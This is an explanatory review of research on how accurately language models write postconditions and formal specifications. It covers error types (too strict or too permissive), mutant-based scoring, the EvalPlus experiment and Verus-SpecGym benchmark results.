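# How accurate are postconditions and formal specifications written by language models?

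## What a specification says and how it can be wrong

A formal specification states precisely, in a notation that a machine can check, which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are right for them. The precondition describes the inputs. The postcondition describes what must hold when the program finishes, usually a relation between input and output. Together they make up a contract. Few programmers write contracts, which *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) attributes to the time and expertise required. Large language models, systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that produce text and code on request, have removed most of that effort because they can write a plausible postcondition in seconds. It is harder to establish whether the postcondition matches the intent, meaning what the person who asked for the program wants it to do.

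The accuracy of a specification matters more now that models also write machine-checked proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a system that starts from fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that programmers write to feed random inputs to their code. The system turns each harness into a theorem that the program never crashes, which a model then proves. The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee what a reader would assume, because nobody wrote the harness to serve as a specification. *Pre-QED* concludes that the hard part of such work has moved from proving theorems to deciding which ones to prove.

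### Running a contract and proving it

The claim that a program meets its contract is usually written as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. Under the standard reading, given in *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the triple holds if, for every input that satisfies P and on which C finishes, the output satisfies Q. A program that loops forever on every input therefore satisfies any contract. Some tools rule this out. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts a method only if it also terminates on every allowed input.

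A contract is vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition P or if every output satisfies its postcondition Q. Such a contract is worthless because it holds for every program, but a verifier will still accept it.

There are two ways to use a contract, and the easier is to run it. In *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models write the precondition and the postcondition as Python functions containing assertions, which are statements that stop the program if their condition is false. The precondition function runs on the inputs before the program starts, and the postcondition function runs on the inputs and outputs after it ends. This requires no proof, and any Python programmer can read the functions. But it checks only the inputs that occur, so a bug that appears only with empty lists stays hidden until someone passes one in.

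The other way is to prove the contract for all allowed inputs before the program runs. In Dafny, the programmer writes the precondition after the keyword `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. Verus, a verifier for Rust, and OpenJML, one for Java, work similarly. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenJML translates the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which tries to show that each one holds on every input and every path through the code. If the solver succeeds with all of them, the program meets its contract. If it fails, the cause is unclear, since correct code with a correct specification may still fail to verify because it lacks intermediate hints such as loop invariants, conditions that hold on every pass through a loop (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026).

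Contracts for a verifier can also cover more values than a computer could ever check one by one, such as all integers. A specification that suits a verifier may therefore need translation before anyone can test it on a concrete input.

### One small task

A programmer wants a function that removes from a list every number that occurs more than once, so that `[1,2,3,2,4]` becomes `[1,3,4]`. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) discuss this example from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. They consider the written description ambiguous because it could also mean that one copy of each repeated number should stay. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading.

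The first was `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))`, which checks that the input and output contain the same number of different values. The input `[1,2,3,2,4]` has four and the right answer `[1,3,4]` has three, so the assertion rejects the right answer. It accepts the right answer when the list has no repeats, so testing only on such lists would not have exposed the error. Under the other reading, where the answer would be `[1,2,3,4]`, the assertion accepts the right answer but also accepts wrong ones. A function that returns its input unchanged always passes, and for this input so would one that returns `[7,8,9,10]`.

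GPT-4's second attempt was `all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input. This accepts `[1,3,4]` and rejects `[1,2,3,4]`, and Endres and colleagues present it as the one that matches the programmer's intent. It never rejects a right answer. It also accepts `[3]`, `[4,3,1]`, `[1,1,1]` and the empty list, because it constrains only the numbers that are in the output and says nothing about those that are missing. In Dafny the same condition, attached to a program that throws its input away, looks like this:

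```
method RemoveDuplicates(numbers: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in result ==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1
{
  result := [];
}
```

The contract is true of this program on every list of integers there is, so the program verifies.

The postcondition `return_list == [i for i in numbers if numbers.count(i) == 1]` fixes the output exactly, so only `[1,3,4]` passes. But the right-hand side is a complete solution to the exercise, which makes the specification a second copy of the program. Endres and colleagues found that models asked for a full postcondition tended to re-implement the function, and that the more complex results were more often wrong. A second copy can still be useful, since it can be slow and obvious where the real program is fast and intricate, and a disagreement between them means at least one is wrong. But it cannot catch a misreading of the exercise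 that went into both. For this reason, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) worded the specifications in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in the proof language Lean, so that none could serve directly as the program.

A middle course is to describe the output without computing it. This takes three conditions, even for a one-line function: a number is in the output exactly when it occurs once in the input, no number appears twice in the output, and the numbers kept stay in their original order. If any condition is left out, some wrong program would satisfy the specification.

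Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found the same misreading in a set of Dafny programs from GPT-4. The model again kept one copy of each repeated value, so the misreading was not specific to one prompt.

### Four errors and what they cost

A condition is too strict if it rejects an input or output that the intent allows, and too permissive if it accepts one that the intent forbids. A contract's precondition and postcondition can each be wrong in either way, so there are four possible errors, and a single contract can contain several of them.

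A postcondition that is too strict, like GPT-4's first, raises false alarms when it runs as an assertion. In that example, the assertion stops the program for returning `[1,3,4]`, which is correct. A verifier given the same postcondition cannot prove that correct code satisfies it. The programmer then looks for a bug that does not exist or, worse, changes the code to satisfy the faulty postcondition.

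If a postcondition is too permissive, a verifier can certify buggy code as correct. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers had verified in Dafny. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues, who were studying faults in verified systems, disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the broken version still verified. A postcondition that is too permissive can also prevent correct calling code from verifying. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies only on the second method's contract. If the caller needs the result `[1,3,4]` to have three elements, the verifier cannot prove this from a postcondition that the empty list also satisfies.

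A slight change to the task makes errors in preconditions easier to see. Suppose the programmer promises that the list will always be sorted, possibly with repeats. A fast program can then compare each number with its neighbours and keep only the numbers that differ from them. On `[1,2,2,3,4]` it correctly returns `[1,3,4]`.

If the precondition leaves out the promise that the list is sorted, it is too permissive. The program must then handle `[1,2,3,2,4]`, where no number equals its neighbour, and it returns the list unchanged, with both 2s. The verifier therefore rejects the program, even though it is correct on every list it will actually receive. Ye and colleagues note that a looser precondition makes the task harder in general, because the program has to satisfy the postcondition on more inputs. If the specification is checked at run time instead, an unsorted list passes the precondition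 check, and the failure surfaces later and in the wrong place, if it surfaces at all.

A precondition that requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before is too strict, because it excludes every list with a repeat. Used as an assertion, it raises a false alarm on `[1,2,2,3,4]`, which is a legitimate input. With a verifier, the problem is harder to notice and more serious, because the guarantee then covers only lists with no duplicates to remove. On those lists, a program that returns its input unchanged meets even the exact postcondition.

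Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate all four errors on a different task, finding the leftmost position of a value in a sorted array:

- a precondition that demands strict increase, and so rejects the valid array `[10,20,20,20,30]`
- a precondition that checks only the array's length, and so accepts the unsorted `[3,2,3]`
- a postcondition with no room for the answer −1, which means "not found"
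- a postcondition that accepts any position where the value occurs, whether or not it is the leftmost

A specification can have a precondition that is too strict and a postcondition that is too weak. Misu and colleagues show a model's contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excludes characters such as `+` and `~`, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition requires a lowercase letter to become a capital letter, but not necessarily the same letter, and allows any result for all other characters. OpenJML verified the contract without errors, so a successful verification alone doesn't show that the precondition needs loosening or that the postcondition needs tightening.

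A verifier tends to expose only two of the four errors. Postconditions that are too strict and preconditions that are too permissive make the contract harder to meet, so they show up as failed proofs. The other two errors, postconditions that are too permissive and preconditions that are too strict, make the contract easier to meet, and the proof goes through. If a model writes both the code and the contract and retries until the verifier accepts, the process filters out the first two errors and keeps the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system that writes looser contracts can look more successful than another system without giving stronger guarantees.

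### The same words for different errors

Most studies call a specification correct if it is not too strict and complete if it is not too permissive. A specification that is both is faithful to the intent. Several studies instead use the logicians' terms "sound" and "complete", which readers need to interpret carefully.

| Study | Precondition too strict | Precondition too permissive | Postcondition too strict | Postcondition too permissive |
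|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | not covered | not covered | incorrect | not bug-complete |
| Lahiri | not covered | not covered | incorrect, or unsound | incomplete |
| Chen and colleagues | incorrect | incomplete | incorrect | incomplete |
| Agarwal and colleagues | incomplete | unsound | incomplete | unsound |
| Ye and colleagues | unsound | incomplete | incomplete | unsound |
| Wang and colleagues | unsound | incomplete | incomplete | unsound |

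A postcondition that Lahiri calls "unsound" is thus one that Agarwal and colleagues call incomplete. The studies disagree over preconditions in substance as well as terminology, because they compare different things. Agarwal and colleagues compare sets of behaviours. If R is the set of input-output pairs that the intent allows and S is the set that the specification allows, the specification is sound if S ⊆ R and complete if R ⊆ S. Ye and colleagues compare sets of programs. They call a specification sound if every program that meets it also meets the reference specification, which the benchmark treats as correct.

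One of their examples shows how the two definitions differ. The task is to remove the element at index `k` from an array `s`, and the right precondition is `k < s.size`. A model might write `k < s.size - 1`, which excludes the last element. This precondition is incomplete if we count behaviours, because it rules out a valid one, but unsound if we count programs, because a program that crashes on the last element now passes. Under Wang and colleagues' definition it is also unsound, but for a different reason. They treat a contract as accepting any input-output pair whose input lies outside its precondition, so a stricter precondition makes the contract accept more pairs.

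Silva and colleagues classify specifications by the inputs and outputs they allow, not by whether they match the programmer's intent. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each allowed input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some allowed input. It is vacuous if it allows no input, and infeasible if some allowed input has no acceptable output. A specification that requires one copy of every number, in order of first appearance, is strong but wrong for the programmer in the example. When the programmer does not care about order, a specification that leaves it open is correct even though it is classified as weak.

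### What stands in for intent

A verifier can compare a program with a specification because both are formal objects. A person's intent is informal and reaches the model as prose, and, as Lahiri argues, no algorithm can confirm that a formal statement agrees with an informal one. The prose may also leave the intent unclear, as in the example of the duplicate numbers. Anyone measuring how often models get specifications right therefore has to choose a stand-in for intent, and four are in common use.

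Tests are the most familiar way to check a specification. A test pairs an input with its right output, and a correct specification must accept the pair. The pair `[1,2,3,2,4]` and `[1,3,4]` exposes the flaw in GPT-4's first assertion. Exposing the flaw in the second takes a deliberately wrong output, such as the empty list, which the assertion wrongly accepts. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) puts tests inside the Dafny program, where the verifier checks them against the contract before anything runs, and reports that this is effective at revealing incomplete postconditions. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and some contain mistakes. In one dataset, Lahiri found the cube of 5 entered as 25, which made a good specification fail.

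A trusted program can produce as many correct answers as needed. Endres and colleagues run a reference solution on each test input and treat its output as the intended output. They assume that the solution always gives the same single answer, which suits their exercises. But when several answers are acceptable, the program produces only one of them, and the others look like errors.

The third stand-in is a reference specification written by an expert. It covers every input, and a verifier can sometimes prove that a model's version is equivalent to it. Comparing the text would not work because, as Zhang and Zhai stress, the same property can be written in many ways. References take a lot of work, because somebody has to write one for each task, and they can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 reference contracts that had looked suspicious in a screening of 762, and judged 36 of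 them probably defective.

The last of the four methods is judgement, in which a person or another model reads the specification and decides whether it is right. Only this method can compare the specification with the intent itself, at least when the reader is the person who wanted the program. But readers overlook things. Lahiri examined a specification from GPT-4 for a method that finds the elements two arrays share. It required every number in the result to occur in both arrays, and no number to appear twice. The people who built the dataset had read it and labelled it strong, but it accepts `[4]` for arrays that share 4 and 5. It has the same gap as `numbers.count(i) == 1`, and changing one symbol, from "implies" to "if and only if", closes it.

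## Asking for a postcondition and scoring it with tests

Tests and trusted programs are the easiest of the four stand-ins for intent to use at scale, because a computer can run them without anyone reading the specification. Endres and colleagues built a scoring procedure from these two, and several later studies have reused or adapted it. It applies to exercises with a prose description, a set of test inputs and a reference program that is assumed to be correct.

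### From an assertion to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the function's name and parameters with the prose description, and writes a postcondition as an assertion. It does not see the test inputs.
2. The reference program runs on every test input, and the assertion checks each output against its input. If the assertion holds every time, the postcondition is test-correct. A single failure makes it incorrect.
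3. A set of mutants runs on the same inputs. A mutant is a faulty version of the program, and its purpose is to show whether the specification rejects wrong behaviour. The postcondition catches a mutant if the assertion fails on at least one of the mutant's outputs.
4. The share of mutants that a test-correct postcondition catches is its bug-completeness score. A postcondition that scores 1 is bug-complete.

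In symbols, let r be the reference program, T the test inputs and M the mutants, and write post(i, o) for the value of the assertion on input i and output o. The postcondition is test-correct if post(i, r(i)) is true for every i in T. Its bug-completeness score is

|{m ∈ M : post(i, m(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |M|

Neither measure is worth much without the other. `assert True` is test-correct on every exercise, and `assert False` catches every mutant.

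In the duplicate-removal exercise, GPT-4's first assertion fails in step 2. Its second, `all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`, is test-correct, so it is then checked against the mutants. Suppose there are three: one keeps one copy of each repeated number, one returns the right numbers in reverse order, and one drops the last number of the right answer. On `[1,2,3,2,4]` they return `[1,2,3,4]`, `[4,3,1]` and `[1,3]`. The assertion fails only on `[1,2,3,4]`, so its score is 1/3. More test inputs would not raise the score, because the assertion never fails on the outputs of the other two programs.

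A model's answers vary from one request to the next, so Endres and colleagues asked for ten postconditions each time. Their measure of correctness, accept@k, is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n available include at least one that is test-correct. It follows pass@k, a common measure for generated code. If c of the n answers are test-correct, then

accept@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

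where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k answers are wrong. With ten answers of which four are right, accept@1 is 0.40. For k = 5 there are 252 possible selections, and only 6 of them contain nothing but wrong answers, so accept@5 is 0.976. The published figure is the average over all exercises.

The jump from 0.40 to 0.976 shows how much the choice of k matters. A high accept@5 is useful to someone who can pick out a correct answer from five, for instance by running tests. For a programmer who has only the description and one answer from the model, accept@1 is the relevant measure.

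### Natural and planted mutants

Programmers have long checked how good their tests are by making mutants, which are copies of a program with one operator changed, such as `<` to `<=`. Endres and colleagues objected that these mutants stay within an edit or two of the correct program, and that they leave out the subtle mistakes people make when they write the whole program differently, with another kind of loop or another library function.

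Instead, they took their mutants from GPT-3.5's incorrect solutions. The model wrote 200 solutions to each exercise, and they kept the ones that failed at least one test. These are natural mutants, because the model wasn't asked to make a mistake. On some exercises too few solutions failed, so they asked GPT-3.5 for another 200 and told it to include an error. The solutions that failed in this second batch are planted mutants.

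They then removed duplicates, so that no two mutants of an exercise failed the same set of tests. This left between 4 and 233 mutants per exercise, with a median of 55. The rule can discard mutants that behave differently. In the duplicate-removal exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged and a program that keeps one copy of each number both fail on exactly the lists that contain repeats, so the rule would keep only one of them. The postcondition "no number appears twice in the output" catches the first program but misses the second, so its score would depend on which one was kept.

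Natural mutants were harder to catch than planted ones. All twelve combinations of model and prompt had a lower average score on natural mutants alone than on the full set, by 0.04 to 0.13. The full set includes the natural mutants, so the difference between natural and planted mutants must be larger.

The likely reason is that when a model tries to solve the exercise and fails, its answer usually still has the right type and a plausible size. A model told to insert an error may make a cruder mistake. The figures for different kinds of assertion fit this explanation. Assertions that check the type of the result caught 27% of all mutants but only 14% of natural ones, while assertions that equate the result with a computed value caught 89% of all mutants and 82% of natural ones.

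Two later sources support the distinction. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, reused mutants from the same collection for 103 of the exercises and compared their length with that of the reference programs. The mutant was longer on 73 exercises and shorter on 18, as one would expect if the mutants were written independently rather than made by small edits. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for hardware designs, where language models reviewed the code instead of assertions checking it. The twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs in model-written designs, but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator. The paper suggests that accidental bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, while a swapped operator is a single visible oddity. Its comparison uses mechanical edits rather than errors planted on request, so it supports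 the distinction less directly.

Chen and colleagues later used the same idea on 2,494 programming problems. They asked three models of different strength for correct solutions and collected the wrong outputs, about 68 per problem. Because these outputs come from the mistakes of particular models, a collection like this becomes dated as models improve and their remaining mistakes change.

### The EvalPlus experiment

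Endres and colleagues introduced these measures in a 2023 experiment. The models they tested are long out of date, but the design is still the clearest illustration of how the request changes the result. They used EvalPlus, which has the same 164 Python exercises as HumanEval but far more tests, an average of 775 per exercise. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and an open model called StarChat.

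The four prompts varied in two ways. Each asked for either a postcondition that captures the function's whole behaviour or a simpler one that captures a single aspect of it, and each included either the description alone or the description and the reference program. Three models answered each prompt ten times for each of 164 exercises, producing 19,680 postconditions. The wording took several attempts, because without some explicit instructions the models tended to return checks of single values, or code that changed the program's state while checking it.

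These are the results for the description alone:

| Model | Request | accept@1 | accept@10 | Average bug-completeness score | Exercises with a bug-complete postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | whole behaviour | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 61.6% |
| GPT-4 | one aspect | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | whole behaviour | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 42.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | one aspect | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 29.3% |
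| StarChat | whole behaviour | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 7.3% |
| StarChat | one aspect | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 6.7% |

GPT-4 was correct more often when asked for a postcondition covering one aspect of a function's behaviour than for one covering all of it, but the narrower postconditions ruled out far fewer incorrect programs. In one exercise, a function must replace each space in a text with an underscore, and any run of more than two spaces with a hyphen. When asked for the whole behaviour, GPT-4 wrote a long assertion that wrongly forbids two underscores in a row, which is the correct output for two spaces. When asked for one aspect, it wrote that the output contains no spaces. This is correct, but a program that deletes every space also satisfies it.

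The simpler request improved correctness in all six comparisons (three models, with and without the reference program), and a paired test gave a p-value of 0.008. It also lowered bug-completeness for every model except StarChat, whose bug-completeness was already very low. StarChat's gain in correctness was small.

Combining many simple assertions helped only slightly. When Endres and colleagues pooled all the test-correct answers that GPT-4 gave to the one-aspect request, the pool caught every mutant on 29.3% of exercises, compared with 26.2% on which a single answer did so. The ten answers to an exercise apparently tended to cover the same easy aspects.

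Explicit requests for variety may work better. In *Beyond Code Generation*, He, Zhai and Pan (2024) gave three small open models the same 164 exercises and asked for one kind of assertion at a time, such as a type check, a boundary case or an equality. The combined assertions from one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, caught 76% of the mutants, compared with 55% for a general prompt with three worked examples. Part of the gain must come from the larger number of assertions. The mutants were also easy ones, which models of the same size had created on request.

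Showing the reference program to the model made no significant difference to correctness (p = 0.42). This is weak evidence, because the test again had only six pairs, and GPT-4's accept@1 on the whole-behaviour request did rise from 0.63 to 0.71. Bug-completeness was about 5% higher on average with the program in the prompt, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.06). Still, the result suggests that a good description of a small exercise already contains nearly everything the model needs. This does not hold for code with thin documentation. On methods from real Java projects, Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better when it could see the code, though its accept@1 was still only 0.39.

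Newer models score higher on the same exercises. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) reran the method and measured an accept@1 of 86.6% for GPT-5 Chat and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Correctness has improved more clearly than completeness. In *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026), Llama 4 Scout was shown the reference program and wrote a test-correct postcondition at the first attempt on 73.3% of exercises, but its completeness on the mutants from 2023 was only 36.0%.

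### What the assertions check

To find out what GPT-4 was asserting, the 2023 study's first two authors developed categories from 230 postconditions, and one author then labelled 670 more. All 900 came from the one-aspect request without the reference program. A third joined several checks with "and", so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of assertion | Example | Share of postconditions | Natural mutants caught | All mutants caught |
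|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | the result is an integer | 47.4% | 14% | 27% |
| Arithmetic bound | the result is at least 0 | 30.8% | 23% | 34% |
| Property of a container | the output is longer than the input | 27.0% | 45% | 57% |
| Arithmetic equality | the first element is twice the input | 17.5% | 82% | 89% |
| Implication | if the text has no "A", the result is false | 12.7% | 58% | 64% |
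| Property of one element | the first element is even | 12.6% | 39% | 53% |
| Format check | the text starts with "ab" | 11.2% | 43% | 57% |
| Property of every element | every character is a letter | 8.3% | 23% | 44% |
| Null check | the result is not empty (`None`) | 4.4% | 40% | 50% |

Type checks were the most common kind of postcondition and the weakest. EvalPlus states the expected types in the function header, which may explain both facts. The model can copy a type check from the header, and a program written under the same header seldom returns the wrong type. GPT-4 usually combined its type checks with something stronger, and only 16% of its postconditions were type checks alone. Most of StarChat's correct answers were type checks alone, which largely explains its score of 0.24.

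Endres and colleagues found no significant relation between the kind of assertion and whether it was correct, but a study by He and colleagues found a very strong one. In the latter, Gemma 1.1, a small open model from Google, produced a correct type check 97% of the time at the first attempt, but a correct equality only 22% of the time. The findings are compatible because GPT-4, in the study by Endres and colleagues, could choose when to write an equality, whereas Gemma had to write one for every exercise, including those whose answer has no short formula. Gemma was also a far weaker model.

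Lenient scoring inflated correctness in the same study by He and colleagues. They let the model return several postconditions per response and counted the response as a success if at least one was correct. With three worked examples in the prompt, all three small models scored between 98% and 100%, but nearly any response that includes a type check passes by this measure. The postconditions caught all the mutants on only 15% to 26% of exercises.

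Some assertions are stronger than a type check but weaker than an equality, and they can look substantial while omitting the main requirement. In an example from Le and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. Llama 4 Scout wrote an assertion that the result is either −1 or a positive number from the list. Every correct answer satisfies this assertion, but so does the output of a program that always returns −1.

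### Where the scores mislead

An incorrect postcondition can count as test-correct if the tests miss the inputs that violate it. When Endres and colleagues rescored GPT-4's postconditions with the original HumanEval tests, which are far fewer than the EvalPlus tests, 7% of the successes at accept@10 were false positives. The EvalPlus tests were more reliable. Among the 900 labelled postconditions, the researchers found that 1.1% had been wrongly accepted, all for one exercise whose tests included no negative numbers.

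Three years later, Lahiri, a coauthor of that paper, retested the highest-scoring GPT-4 postcondition for each of 155 exercises, using 100 varied inputs per postcondition written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six postconditions that had passed all the EvalPlus tests failed on the new inputs. Testing did not finish for 33 exercises, so the failure rate is 6 in 122, or about 5%. The true rate could be lower, because the exercise descriptions may rule out some of the inputs, or higher, because 100 inputs won't reveal every error.

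Far fewer postconditions survive when a tool searches for counterexamples. Richter and Wehrheim ran CrossHair, which explores the paths through a Python program using symbolic values instead of concrete ones, for up to 60 seconds on each reference program and postcondition. Of GPT-5 Chat's postconditions, 86.6% were test-correct, but only 13.0% survived the search.

Most of that gap comes from missing preconditions. One exercise asks for the largest prime factor of a number n and specifies that n is greater than 1 and not prime. The assertion from the 2023 experiment checks that the result divides n and has no smaller divisor except 1. CrossHair reports a violation at n = 1, which the exercise excludes but the assertion allows. Between 76% and 82% of the postconditions in the rerun allowed such inputs. The prompt had not asked for preconditions. When Richter and Wehrheim requested one as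 well, 81.1% of GPT-5 Chat's contracts passed.

Test-correctness is a reasonable estimate of how a postcondition will behave as an assertion in a program that receives only legal inputs. But it is almost no evidence that the postcondition is ready for a verifier, because a verifier considers every input the contract doesn't exclude.

The prime-factor assertion is also too permissive. It doesn't require the largest prime factor, so for n = 12 it accepts 2 as well as the correct answer, 3. It also accepts 1 for any n, because 1 divides every number and has no smaller divisors. These errors affect the score only if some mutant returns a smaller prime factor or 1.

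Every bug-completeness score depends on the mutants used. It is easier to catch all the mutants in an exercise with 4 than in one with 233. Lahiri found that on 13 of the 116 exercises that passed his retest, GPT-4's highest-scoring postcondition constrained only the type of the result, yet each of these had caught at least one mutant. Zhang and Zhai removed up to half of the model-written mutants from their own benchmark, and each model's average completeness hardly changed. This suggests that average scores don't depend much on the number of mutants, but it doesn't show whether they depend on the kind, because all of theirs were small edits to a correct method.

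The mutants must also stay hidden from the model. Le and colleagues let Llama 4 Scout revise its postconditions using their results on the tests and mutants, and completeness rose from 36.0% to 89.6%. Some of that gain is real improvement, but the score is no longer an independent measurement because it guided the revisions. Fresh mutants would be needed to measure how much of the gain generalizes.

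The score also rewards models for writing the program a second time. A postcondition that recomputes the right answer and compares it with the output gets a perfect score, because every mutant gives a wrong answer on at least one test. Endres and colleagues found that bug-completeness was slightly higher when the prompt included the reference program, and they attributed this to more of the postconditions being re-implementations of it.

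Such a postcondition deserves its score on the benchmark because it agrees with a program known to be correct. In ordinary use nobody has that program, and a postcondition that reimplements the function repeats any misreading of the task that went into the function. If the model sees the function first and copies its method, it may also copy the bug. The EvalPlus experiment could not have detected this problem because it showed the models only correct code.

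More recently, *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) generated specifications in Lean and used model judges to reject any postcondition that restates a solution algorithm. Each accepted postcondition came with a second version that a computer can run on tests, and a proof that the two versions agree on every valid input. Experts reviewed 300 of these problems and still found 9 in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the task.

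## Specifying self-contained problems from their descriptions

Even when a Python postcondition passes its tests, a verifier still needs a full contract in a logical language, including a precondition. Agarwal and colleagues built *Verus-SpecGym* to measure how often a model can write such a contract from a description alone. It contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. A typical description gives the limits on the input, the required output and a few worked examples.

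The model works as an agent that can run commands, read error messages and revise its files over many steps before it submits. It starts from a file with an empty precondition, an empty postcondition, and input and output data types that it cannot change. It also has the Verus documentation, a finished specification for a different problem, and the evaluator's source code. It can check its draft against three sample cases that a correct specification accepts, but it is never shown a case that a specification should reject. Each problem has a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50.

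After submission, the evaluator runs hidden cases in four groups, one for each error that a contract can contain:

| Hidden cases | Right verdict | Error they expose | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | precondition accepts | precondition too strict | 80 |
| Invalid inputs | precondition rejects | precondition too permissive | 21 |
| Right outputs | postcondition accepts | postcondition too strict | 78 |
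| Wrong outputs | postcondition rejects | postcondition too permissive | 55 |

The model solves a problem only if its specification gives the right verdict on every case.

### Testing a formula on a concrete case

A Verus specification often cannot run on a test case as a Python assertion does, because it may range over infinitely many values. In 2024 Lahiri proposed testing specifications symbolically in languages such as Dafny and F*, by using the verifier to decide each concrete case. Agarwal and colleagues start the same way and add a fallback for cases the verifier cannot decide.

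One of their problems gives two numbers and asks for all the whole numbers from one to the other, arranged in pairs so that the two members of a pair share no divisor except 1. For the range 3 to 6, the answer (4, 5), (3, 6) is wrong because 3 divides both 3 and 6. To find out whether a postcondition rejects this answer, the evaluator goes through these steps:

1. It writes the input and the answer into the file as constants, adds an assertion that the postcondition accepts them, and asks Verus for a proof.
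2. It asks Verus to prove the opposite assertion, that the postcondition rejects them.
3. If neither proof succeeds, it compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs that code on the case, which normally returns true or false.

The evaluator needs both proof attempts because a failed proof is inconclusive. The third step works only for formulas that a program can evaluate, such as those with "for every i from 0 to n". Verus already had a translator for simple formulas of this kind, and Agarwal and colleagues extended it to sets, maps and formulas with several variables. They also switched off the proof that the translated code matches the formula, since that proof can fail even when the code is good enough for testing. For the two best models, running the code settled a large share of the postcondition cases. Preconditions more often needed only the solver.

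For the pairing problem, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct answer satisfies this, but so does the incorrect pair (3, 6), so the specification failed.

### Cases that competitors wrote to break programs

The official Codeforces tests pair valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can show only that a specification is too strict. Most of the cases that a specification should reject come from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors submit to break another competitor's program after it has passed the official tests. A correct precondition must reject the inputs that Codeforces ruled invalid and accept the rest. When the input is valid, the attacked program's output also tests the postcondition, which should reject the output if the hack succeeded and accept it if the hack failed.

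These wrong outputs resemble the natural mutants in the EvalPlus experiment because they come from serious attempts at a solution. People wrote these attempts, so the cases do not depend on the weaknesses of one model. The invalid inputs are also demanding, because Agarwal and colleagues removed malformed ones, such as a word in place of a number, and kept those that look normal but violate a guarantee in the problem. For example, one problem guarantees that four of the given sticks can form a rectangle, and one of its invalid inputs has no two sticks of the same length. The cases also exposed errors that GPT-5.3 Codex missed when it judged its own specifications by reading them.

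### Scores on Verus-SpecGym

The results date from May 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones at the top:

| Model | Right on all four groups | Right on the cases it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 21.5% | 24.8% |

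The right-hand column shows what a benchmark would report if it contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. On that measure GPT-5.3 Codex is about 6 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on the full measure it is 20 points behind. Of the GPT-5.3 Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about one in four also accepted something they should not, compared with about one in eighteen for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from specifications that accept too much, an error the sample cases did not help them detect.

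The open models had a more basic problem, since many of their specifications did not compile. Agarwal and colleagues report that such errors dominate the results in several groups. The scores on valid inputs are consistent with this. Valid inputs should be the easiest group, because a precondition that accepts everything gets full marks on it, yet Kimi K2.6 passed only 35% of these cases on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex passed over 90%. Opus 4.6 passed 71%, so it too probably lost many problems to specifications that produced no verdict. Its score may reflect trouble with Verus, or running out of budget early, as much as trouble capturing intent.

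Compilation errors account for a much smaller share of GPT-5.3 Codex's failures. Its specifications failed on 245 problems, and 54 of these specifications did not compile. Of the 527 that compiled, 64% were right, still well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on all problems. Problems that Verus cannot express can't account for many of the failures either, because at least one model wrote a fully passing specification for at least 86% of the problems.

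Success on individual problems also varied from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.3 Codex had similar overall scores in three runs on the whole benchmark (57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%), but it specified 75.6% of the problems correctly at least once and only 34.8% all three times. Someone with a good set of tests could take advantage of this variation by asking repeatedly and keeping the specifications that pass. Without tests, it is hard to know which of three differing specifications to trust.

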